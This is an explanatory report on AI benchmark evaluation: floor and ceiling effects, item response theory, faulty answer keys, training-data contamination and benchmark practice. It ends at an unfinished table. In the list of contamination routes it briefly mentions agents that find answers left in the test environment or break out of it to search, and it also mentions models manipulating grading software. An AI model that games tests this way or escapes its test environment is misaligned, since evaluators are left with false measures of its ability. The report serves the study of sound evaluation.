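# Floor effects, ceiling effects and training-data contamination in AI evaluations

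## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, says that good evaluations inform decisions such as whether to buy or deploy an AI system. It also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

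A score can inform such decisions only if better models score higher and the score comes from the ability under test. The first condition fails when the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for the models in question, and the second fails when the benchmark's answers were in a model's training data.

### How a benchmark works

The design is older than today's language models. Introducing *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarises it in three steps: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow any method on the training set, and rank the models on the test set. The split matters because a model can memorise and repeat its training examples, so only unseen examples show whether it has learnt something that carries over to new cases.

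Items take several forms. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, has an item that begins "Predators eat" and offers four endings: lions, humans, bunnies and grass. The answer key gives bunnies, and scoring software compares the model's choice with the key. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each item describes a function, the model writes the code, and the software runs that code against tests. For open-ended questions, evaluators often have another language model grade the answers against written criteria. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right.

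The chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 25% on items with four options, 50% on items with two, and close to zero on items that call for a number or a piece of code. A score of 30% is therefore little better than guessing on a four-option test, but on a test with free-form answers it means that the model solved nearly a third of the items. At the top of the scale, a model that makes no mistakes will score only about 98% if the answer key is wrong on two items in a hundred.

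A benchmark score depends on more than the model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five factors: the model, the software that runs the test, how much effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's best performance, the population from which the items come, and whether the model had prior access to the answers.

### Base models, post-training and the public web

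Developers make a language model in two broad stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Because it has not been trained to answer questions as an assistant would, evaluators commonly use few-shot prompting. They place several solved examples before the test question, so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same format.

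Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or into an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. It uses far less data than pretraining. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the main pretraining collection for the language model Olmo 3 was 6 terabytes. The post-training data was under 5 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. It consisted of 2 million prompts with model answers, 260,000 pairs of responses in which one is preferable to the other, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which trains the model by reward.

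Language models made the old split between training and test data hard to enforce. Researchers publish benchmark items for others to use, and copies spread through code repositories and papers. Developers who collect large amounts of text from the web will unintentionally pick up some of those copies. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) describe this overlap in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* and add that test items can also reach a model later, during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) or after its release. They also note that language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them word for word.

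Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave one HumanEval problem to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, and let it continue writing after its answer. It wrote out the benchmark's next four problems, none of which were in the prompt, in their original order and each with the official solution. One of them included the original misspelling "examble".

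Developers can try to remove test items from the training data, which is called decontamination. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report on the model of that name, describes a search for runs of words that match benchmark items. The developers concentrated on midtraining, a late stage of base-model training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. They gave less attention to the much larger body of text used earlier.

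### Scores that bunch together, and scores that mislead

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to check a benchmark's difficulty before they use it, because benchmarks that are "too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models". The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

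Suppose that three successive models from one developer score 25%, 26% and 25% on a four-option test, all at the chance level. The third model may know much more than the first, but if every item is too hard for all three, they are in effect guessing, and on a hundred-item test the one-point difference is a single lucky guess. This is a floor effect. Now suppose that the three models score 97%, 97% and 98% on an easier test. The last point could reflect a real improvement, but it could equally reflect luck or a faulty answer key that happened to match the third model's mistake. This is a ceiling effect. Neither set of scores supports the conclusion that the developer made no progress across the three models.

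Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as "the loss of reliable discriminative power among state-of-the-art models". The reference to state-of-the-art models matters because floors and ceilings depend on which models are compared. The same test can leave a small base model at chance level, rank middling models well, and be saturated for the strongest assistants.

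Contamination is a different kind of fault. Suppose a benchmark's website shows a chemistry question with its answer, option C, and that page is in a model's training text. If the model answers C, the scoring software marks it correct, just as it would for a model that had worked out the chemistry. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. An examiner might investigate what the second student had seen, but people outside the company that built a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data.

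Floor and ceiling effects are visible in the scores. Anyone who knows that the chance level is 25% can see that scores of 25%, 26% and 25% carry no information. A contaminated score, however, looks like any other good score. Contamination can also put a weaker model above a stronger one when only the weaker model's training data included the leaked items.

### Five routes by which answers reach a model

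The chemistry example involves the most obvious route for contamination. Angulo and colleagues define contamination more broadly, as information correlated with the answer reaching the model by some route other than the ability the score is supposed to reflect. They sort these routes into five types, based on when the information arrives and what it is about.

1. The item itself. The training text contains the question and its answer, either word for word (an exact duplicate) or in a paraphrase or translation (a semantic duplicate). Keeping the test out of public view prevents this.
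2. The source document. A private medical benchmark may draw on published case reports, and if those reports are in the training text, the model can recall the diagnosis without ever having met the question. The remedy is to control where items come from, or to write items whose answer no single document states.
3. An outcome known by the time of training. An item may call for a prediction of which gene causes a disease, though scientists identified the gene before the model's training data ends. Only items about matters still unresolved at that date avoid the problem.
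4. A familiar question pattern. The item is new but its template is not, and the model fails once someone renames the people in a word problem, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Evaluators can check for this by reporting scores on such altered versions beside the original score.
5. An answer obtained during the test. An agent may find the solution in a file left in the test environment or on the web, or it may break out of the environment to look for it. Evaluators have to isolate the environment and read the record of what the agent did.

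Other researchers have studied some of these routes separately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) covers the third. In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet, but it may already have information about the outcomes. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers agents that search the web during a test. In the worst case, the search returns a page with both the question and its answer, and the agent can simply copy the answer.

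Angulo and colleagues mainly argue that a private test set closes only the first route. The argument is straightforward for source documents, known outcomes and familiar patterns, since none of them requires the test item to have leaked. Keeping the medical questions secret, for example, does not prevent a model from training on the case reports, which were on the web before anyone wrote the questions.

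The claim needs some qualification for answers obtained during the test. If the items and answers have never been online, an agent cannot find the benchmark by searching, so secrecy does remove one common form of the problem. The agent could still find the source document or read a solution in the software's version history. The paper also seems right that this kind of contamination is specific to a particular run of a particular model, and that a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance for everyone who will use it.

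The scheme has some limitations. Angulo and colleagues distinguish exposure to a test item from exposure to its source document by asking whether keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure. A textbook that poses the same problem in other words fits neither category well, because secrecy would not have kept it out of the training data and nobody wrote the item from it. They also exclude grader gaming, in which a model manipulates the scoring software without learning anything about the answers, because they say it needs a different remedy. They have not yet tested the five routes against a broad set of documented cases, although they audited 38 evaluation documents and found none that addressed all five.

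### Practising for a test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a score without any test item entering the training data. A developer who knows what sort of questions the benchmark contains can train the model on many similar ones and drill it in the expected answer format. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and keep the word "benchleaking" for test items that enter training. After benchmaxxing, a model does well on the benchmark and worse on altered or freshly written versions of it. The clearest sign of benchleaking is a model that reproduces test items absent from its prompt, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did. However, a model that reproduces no test items may still have been trained on them.

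In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) take a milder view of such preparation. They use "training on the test task" to mean the growing set of practices that draw on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they say it is not malpractice. A student who works through past papers is not cheating either. But such training distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it.

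Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Newer models seemed to reach higher accuracy than older ones for the same amount of pretraining computation, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for training on the test task. After the adjustment, accuracy also began to rise at a much smaller model size. So small models had scored near the floor partly because they were unfamiliar with the task, and training on the test task is relevant to floor effects as well as to contamination.

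Angulo and colleagues count their fourth route, the familiar question pattern, as contamination, while Qin and colleagues class training on similar data as benchmaxxing. The disagreement is mostly over a label, but leaked test items and practice on similar problems need different remedies. Deleting test items from the training data fixes a leak, but it has no effect on a model that has practised on ten thousand similar problems. For that model, evaluators need altered items or some correction for practice.

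### Open tests and secret tests

Publishing a benchmark makes it easier to check but harder to protect from contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators inspect the items by hand where they can and consider whether others have already reported results on the same benchmark. Open publication makes both easy, because outsiders can find errors in the answer key and repeat the measurement. But later models may train on any copies outsiders make. The Network also recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

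Keeping a test private also makes its difficulty harder to judge. When a model scores 98% on a public test, anyone can check whether the items it missed are hard or contain errors. Only the owner of a private test can check this, so everyone else has to rely on the owner's account.

Even private items may not stay private once evaluators use them, because testing a company's model over the internet sends the company the questions. According to Angulo and colleagues, Balloccu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by evaluating closed models through web interfaces. Replacing exposed items with new ones helps against such leaks, but it also weakens comparisons with earlier models, which were tested on different items.

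## The statistics of floors, ceilings and leaked questions

Psychometrics, the statistical study of educational and psychological tests, had formulas for floors and ceilings long before anyone tested a language model, and it also has one for leaked questions. These formulas are part of item response theory, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. AI researchers apply the theory by treating each model as a test-taker.

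### The information in one item

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, worked out a version of the theory that researchers still use. The chance P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It approaches 0% for much weaker test-takers and 100% for much stronger ones. The larger the item's discrimination, a, the more steeply P rises around the 50% point. If every item has the same a, the formula reduces to a simpler model that Georg Rasch published in 1960.

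Nobody observes ability directly, and its scale is partly a convention. Birnbaum points out that we can freely choose the curve for one item, but that choice fixes the scale, and the curves of all the other items are then a matter of fact. He also assumes local independence, meaning that for a test-taker of a given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. The variance of the total score is then the sum of the item variances, each equal to P(1 − P), where P is the test-taker's chance of success on that item.

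Birnbaum's measure of a test's precision at a given ability is called information. It is the squared slope of the expected score divided by the variance of the score, so it is high where a small difference in ability moves the score a lot compared with chance variation. For one item, the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), which gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

With a = 1, the information is 0.25 for an item that the model passes half the time, 0.09 at a 90% pass rate, about 0.03 at 97% and about 0.01 at 99%. It falls in the same way as the pass rate approaches 0%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that, for language models, an answer carries little information when its outcome was nearly certain beforehand.

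An item can therefore be excellent for one model and useless for another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the same point about whole tests, where an information value applies to one ability level rather than to the test overall. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), higher discrimination adds a lot of information when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability but only a little when it is far away, which is why adaptive tests pick items near the model's estimated ability.

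Many items in real benchmarks carry little information. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items. They had to set aside 1,685 items (8%) because every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Those items could not distinguish between the models, which dated from 2023 to 2026 and ranged from very small to the strongest available. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar pattern on three safety benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio. For a model of median ability, the vast majority of items carried little information, and a few highly discriminating items carried most of it.

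*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the calculated information was close to zero for a large share of items, especially for the weakest and strongest models. But the calculation treats each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in that estimate largely removed the near-zero values, so an evaluator who deletes every item with near-zero calculated information could discard useful ones.

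### The same two models on four tests

Suppose a developer releases a model and then a successor whose ability is 0.2 higher. If a = 1, this gain raises the odds of a correct answer by 22% on every item. Both models take four tests, each with 1,000 items of equal difficulty. The older model gets 50% of the items right on the first test and 97% on the second. On each of the other two, it can answer only 3% of the items without guessing, and one of these two tests is multiple choice with four options per item.

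For the four-option test, the formula needs a guessing floor. Birnbaum assumes that a test-taker who does not know the answer guesses and is right with probability c. The chance of a correct answer becomes c + (1 − c)P, where P is now the chance of knowing the answer. With four options, c is 0.25, so a model that knows 3% of the answers should score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.03, or 27.25%.

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a score. For n items of equal difficulty, it is the square root of P(1 − P)/n, where P is the expected score.

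| Test (1,000 items) | Older model | Newer model | Rise in points | Standard error of one score | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50.00% | 54.98% | 4.98 | 1.58 | 3.2 |
| Easy | 97.00% | 97.53% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| Hard, free-form answers | 3.00% | 3.64% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Hard, four options | 27.25% | 27.73% | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.3 |

Ability improves by the same amount in every row. On the medium test, this raises the score by 5.0 points, clearly more than chance typically would. On the easy test, it raises the score by half a point, about as much as chance typically does. On the hard four-option test, the gain is also half a point, but chance typically moves the score by nearly three times that.

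On the medium test, the older model fails 500 items. The newer model should pass about 50 of them, and chance variation is about 16 items. On the easy test, the older model fails only 30 items. Having so few failures reduces the chance variation to about 5 items, but it also leaves less room for improvement, so the newer model should pass only about 5 more items.

The signal shrinks faster than the error because a small gain in ability raises the score by roughly a × gain × P(1 − P), whereas the standard error is proportional to the square root of P(1 − P). As P rises from 50% to 97%, the signal falls to less than an eighth of its value, but the error falls only to about a third. A test would need about 8,600 items at 97% to match the information in 1,000 items at 50%.

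Guessing makes a floor much worse because it adds noise and hides part of the gain. On the hard four-option test, the older model solves 30 items and guesses on the other 970. It gets about 242 of those right, give or take 13. The newer model solves about 6 more items, but the older one would guess one or two of these correctly anyway, so the score rises by only about 5 items. The test would need roughly 100,000 such items to be as informative as 1,000 free-form items at 50% accuracy.

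Near the ceiling, guessing does little harm because few items are left to guess. If the easy test had four options per item, the rise would be about 0.8 standard errors instead of 1.0. Guessing also raises the most informative score, from 50% on a free-form test to about 68% on a four-option test. Even at that score, a four-option item gives only about 60% as much information as a free-form item does at 50%.

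Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which makes the total score a poor guide to how much information the test still provides. At any given average score, a mixed test provides less information than one whose items are equally difficult, if a is the same for every item. In an extreme case, a benchmark might have 970 items that every model passes and 30 that none can pass. Every model would then score 97%, and the test would provide no information about any of them. However, a mixed test works over a wider range of abilities, since some of its items may still be near the right difficulty after models improve.

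### The error of a difference

The figures above compare the rise with the error of a single score, but chance affects both models' scores. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025), which is about 1.4 times the error of one score. The rise is then 2.2 standard errors on the medium test, 0.7 on the easy test and 0.2 on the hard four-option test. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the improvement would be significant only on the medium test.

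Evaluators can often do better by comparing the models item by item. On a real benchmark, two models tend to pass the same easy items and fail the same hard ones. This shared variation cancels when the evaluator takes the difference on each item and then averages. The variance of the difference is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting gain "free" because it needs no new data, and recommends the paired calculation wherever practical. If the correlation between the two models' item scores is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score, which brings the difference back to 3.2 standard errors on the medium test and 1.0 on the easy one. Pairing helps less on the hard four-option test, because most correct answers there are lucky guesses, which are unrelated between the two models.

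Even with perfect overlap, the easy test does not show a statistically significant difference between the models. Suppose the newer model passes every item the older one passed and five more. If the two models were equally good, each item on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. All five would favor the same model in one case out of sixteen, or about 6%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. On the medium test, the models would differ on 50 items, and the probability of all 50 favoring the same model by chance would be effectively zero.

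Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them. A thousand such questions contain less independent evidence than a thousand separate ones, so the ordinary standard error is too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for these benchmarks, which treats questions about the same passage as related.

### Wrong answer keys

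The formula so far lets the chance of a correct answer approach 100%. In 1981, Barton and Lord added a fourth number, d, to allow for a ceiling below that. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes d as a limit for carelessness, since able people sometimes slip on items they could solve. The chance of a correct answer becomes c + (d − c)P, which levels off at d as ability increases.

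Land and Bikel use d to look for faulty answer keys in AI benchmarks. A strong enough model will almost always match a correct key, so d is close to 1. When the key is wrong, stronger models do not match it more often, so d is low.

Wrong answer keys change how to read a score near the top. If 20 items on a 1,000-item test have wrong keys, a model that answers every item correctly scores 98%. A model that scores 97% is marked wrong on 30 items, but 20 of those are errors in the key. It has solved 970 of the 980 sound items, or 99%, so a later model has 10 items left to improve on rather than 30.

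Weaker models can also score higher than stronger ones on faulty items. If a four-option item has the wrong answer marked as correct, a model that guesses will match the key a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the right answer never will. As models improve, their scores on these items fall, which offsets a small part of their gains on the valid items.

Land and Bikel look for this reversal by fitting each item's results twice, once assuming that a very strong model would match the answer key and once assuming that it would not. They flag the item if the second fit is better. They flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or about 5%. The share was under 1% in most of the mathematics sets they took from established benchmarks, but 32% in one part of RM-Bench, where a model must choose the better of two responses.

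As a check, the language model GPT-5.4 weighed the judgements of several strong models and found a wrong or debatable label on 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others. This supports the method, but the check is not fully independent of it, because both rely on the judgements of strong models. The method also cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a question on which the strong models all give the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for people to review the item.

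Agreement with a wrong answer key can also be a sign of contamination, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat its errors. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which score responses for use in training other models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which may have included the labels, but they may also have tuned it towards this kind of benchmark. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the developers have not released the training data.

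### What a leak does to a score

Examination boards reuse questions, and candidates sometimes pass them on. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, model what happens to an item after a leak. Some candidates have seen it and always answer correctly, while the rest do as well as before. The same reasoning applies to a model that has memorised part of a benchmark. If p is its true accuracy and q is the chance that it answers from memory an item it would otherwise fail, then

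observed score = p + q(1 − p)

This is the guessing formula with q in place of c. The textbook *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory* (2022) gives the effect of guessing in this form. Evaluators know c roughly from the number of options, but people outside the developer usually have no way to know q.

If q = 0.2, a model with a true accuracy of 40% on a hard test scores 52%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% on an easy test scores 92%. The leak adds 12 points on the hard test and 2 on the easy one because memorization can only help with items that the model would otherwise fail. Contamination therefore inflates scores most on hard tests, which also have the most room to show progress.

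The same leak hides part of any later improvement. If true accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the observed score rises from 52% to 60%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 8. In general, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − q. On the medium test described earlier, a leak of this size would cut the rise from 5.0 points to 4.0, or from 3.2 standard errors to 2.6.

An observed accuracy of 52% is consistent with a true accuracy of 52% if no questions leaked, 40% if the leaked share q is 0.2, or 20% if q is 0.4. Collecting more items of the same kind would only make the 52% estimate more precise, so evaluators need other evidence about q.

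If q is the same for every model, the ranking does not change, because the observed score still rises with true accuracy. The gaps narrow, though, because weaker models gain more points. On a hard test, even a small leak can change the ranking if only some models benefit from it. Suppose one model leads another by 0.2 in ability and only the weaker one benefits from a leak. If the weaker model's true accuracy is 10%, its observed score matches the stronger model's once q reaches about 2%. The required q is about 10% at a true accuracy of 50%, and about 17% at 90%.

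### When leaks are not random

As defined above, q refers only to items that the model would otherwise fail. An investigator is more likely to learn what share of the whole benchmark the model has memorised. Using that share as q means assuming that the model is as likely to have memorised an item it would otherwise fail as one it would pass. Chen and colleagues make the equivalent assumption for human candidates, that their chance of having seen a leaked item does not depend on their ability.

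How much memorisation raises a score depends on which items are memorised. If a model with a true accuracy of 40% memorises a random 20% of the items, its score rises by 12 points. If it could already solve all the memorised items, the score does not change, and if it would have failed them all, the score rises by the full 20 points.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that hard items are less likely than easy ones to leak into training text, because specialists write them under controlled conditions and circulate them less widely. If so, the formula that uses the overall share overstates the inflation. Their argument is plausible for benchmarks that combine common questions with specially commissioned ones, but they do not measure how often easy and hard items leak. The argument is weaker for a benchmark published as a single file, since anyone who copies the file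 copies the hard items too.

The rule that leakage mutes real gains holds only when q stays constant, but q can change from one model to the next. If true accuracy rises from 40% to 50% while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the observed score rises from 52% to 70%, so a gain of 10 points looks like 18. If the developer instead removes the leaked items before training the new model, q falls to 0 and the observed score drops from 52% to 50%, although the model has improved.

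Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested whether questions had leaked to some models more than others. Psychometricians require an item to work the same way for all test-takers of equal ability, especially if they use it to link different tests on one scale. A leaked item breaks this requirement because it is easier for those who have seen it. Xiao and Cheng looked for such items by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, using answers from 47 public models to four benchmarks that other researchers had released in 2024.

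Models ranked almost identically on the original questions and the paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng also simulated leaks that favoured half the models on half the items. The ranking changed appreciably only once the advantage reached about 16 percentage points, whereas 95% of the real cases were at or below 3.5 points. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both the paraphrases and a set of newly written questions.

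This is good evidence that unequal leaks of exact wording did not distort those rankings much, but weaker evidence about contamination in general. As Xiao and Cheng acknowledge, their method cannot detect a leak that all the models share, so the claim in their title that contamination inflates scores needs support from other research. The comparison with paraphrases also missed models they knew had trained on the paraphrased test, although the newly written questions did detect them. And a correlation across 47 models of very different ability is a lenient test for anyone choosing between two close competitors, because their order can change while the correlation barely changes.

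## Which tests register improvements in a base model

Researchers can check a benchmark most directly by running it on models that they already have good reason to rank by ability. Pretraining produces such models, because developers save copies of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint has learnt from more text than the one before. Developers also train models of several sizes on the same text. If a model keeps getting better at predicting text while its benchmark score stays flat, the benchmark is probably too hard, too easy or too noisy for it, although the model may instead be improving in ways the benchmark does not cover.

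Most of this research concerns floors, because the small models on which developers try out their ideas may never rise above chance level.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In the paper's graphs, scores on some tasks stayed low across a range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities really arrive this way, a dangerous one could appear in a larger model without warning.

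Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the task score only from about 0.1% to 0.6%, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 lifts the score from about 20% to 60%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a long plateau followed by a jump.

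Small test sets make the plateau look even flatter. On a 100-item test, a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero about nine times out of ten, so it appears to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then scored the same outputs by how many tokens (words or pieces of words, here groups of digits) would have to change to make the answer correct, and scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

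"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks with 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under just two of these methods. One gives full credit for picking the right option, the other gives full credit for matching the target text exactly, and both give no credit otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

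Later studies found jumps that discontinuous metrics do not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots checkpoints' scores against pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. On MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed flat at first and began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain value. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve at the same point, even though both are continuous metrics.

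*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained addition models from different random starting points and tested whether their skill carried over to sums of other lengths. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the paper replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer. Whether a model of a given size acquires such a skill may therefore depend partly on luck.

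Two reviews, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), argue that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a jump in the underlying ability, but some abilities may still arrive suddenly. Their result is useful for choosing a test in either case, because a flat score can hide progress that a different score would show.

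### Scoring the probability of the right answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Evaluators can use these probabilities to score an item without asking the model to answer it:

1. Give the model the question, followed by the correct answer.
2. Read off the probability that the model assigned to each token of the answer, given everything before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer.
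4. Take the negative logarithm. In base 2, the result is a number of bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.
5. Divide by the length of the answer in bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte.

The result is called bits per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

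One OpenBookQA item begins "Predators eat", and its correct ending is "bunnies". If an early checkpoint gives "bunnies" a probability of 1 in 128 and a later one gives it 1 in 16, the answer's negative log probability falls from 7 bits to 4. Dividing by the word's seven bytes gives a score that falls from 1.00 to 0.57 bits per byte. If both checkpoints give "lions" a higher probability than "bunnies", both get the item wrong and accuracy does not change.

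The logarithm also removes the plateau from the ten-step task, because it turns the product of ten probabilities into a sum.

| Accuracy per step | Whole task right | Bits for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 7.4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.7 |

Most of the fall in bits happens while the task score is still close to zero. At higher step accuracies, the task score shows improvement more clearly. Between step accuracies of 0.8 and 0.95, it rises by 49 points while the bits fall by only 2.5.

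Scoring by probability requires a reference answer, and a model that would give an equally good answer in other words gets no credit for it. A fall in bits per byte shows that the model assigns the right answer a higher probability than before, but it may still assign a wrong answer a higher one. Memorising the reference answer also lowers bits per byte directly, so this kind of scoring does not protect against contamination.

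### Repeated attempts and easier answer formats

For mathematics and code, evaluators can let the model try each problem several times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@16 is about 15%. Doubling the success rate to 2% raises pass@1 by one percentage point but pass@16 by about 13. The method works only when answers are hard to guess, because sixteen random guesses on a four-option question include the right letter about 99% of the time.

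Whether a test registers improvement also depends on its answer format. In the most familiar format, the model sees lettered options and must reply with a letter. A base model may know the answer without having learnt to connect it with its letter. Evaluators can instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option. *Olmo 3* grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked 70 models, and found that comparing full-text options ranked the models much as freely written answers did, while the lettered format ranked them differently.

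Scoring software marks some correct freely written answers wrong because it checks them against a list of acceptable answers that is often incomplete. The Olmo 3 developers therefore converted five benchmarks that used freely written answers to multiple choice. They kept the original questions and answers, had a language model write plausible wrong options, and reviewed 200 sample questions from each benchmark by hand.

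Their results show that the answer format can greatly distort a comparison between models. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations and passages, Google's base model Gemma 3 27B scored 12% with freely written answers and 96% with multiple choice. Olmo 3 32B scored 74% and 96%. Guessing accounts for some of the rise, but because the two models do equally well on multiple choice, the 62-point gap in their freely written answers probably has more to do with how they phrase their answers than with how well they read.

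Converting a test to multiple choice can also solve one problem but create a ceiling effect. On the multiple-choice version of SQuAD, a reading test, eleven of the twelve larger base models in the Olmo 3 comparison scored between 95.7% and 98.2%, which leaves little room to rank them.

### Measuring signal and noise

Developers often use small models to decide how to train a large one. For example, they might train one small model on each of two collections of text, then train the large model on the collection that produced the better scores. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) examines which of 30 benchmarks make such decisions reliable.

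Their definition of signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

Noise is how much one model's score wobbles between the last few checkpoints of its training, when its ability is changing little:

noise = standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores / their mean

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Suppose a group of small models averages 40%, with a best score of 43% and a worst of 37%. The signal is 6/40, or 0.15. If one model's score typically moves by half a point between checkpoints, the noise is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, and the ratio is 12. A ratio near 1 would mean that the gap between the best and worst models is about as large as the typical change in one model's score between checkpoints.

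The noise between checkpoints is only one source of chance variation. Heineman and colleagues tested whether it could stand in for others. They trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, varying the random starting point in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, the noise between final checkpoints closely tracked both kinds of variation (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Measuring it also takes much less compute, since it needs no extra training.

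The main test used models trained on 25 text collections, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, the researchers checked whether the small models ranked the two collections in the same order as the largest models did. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rankings agreed, which would be 50% by chance. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

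Heineman and colleagues then rescored the benchmarks in bits per byte. The table compares this measure with each benchmark's usual score. The ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters. The decision accuracies show how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking of models with 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
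|---|---|---|---|---|
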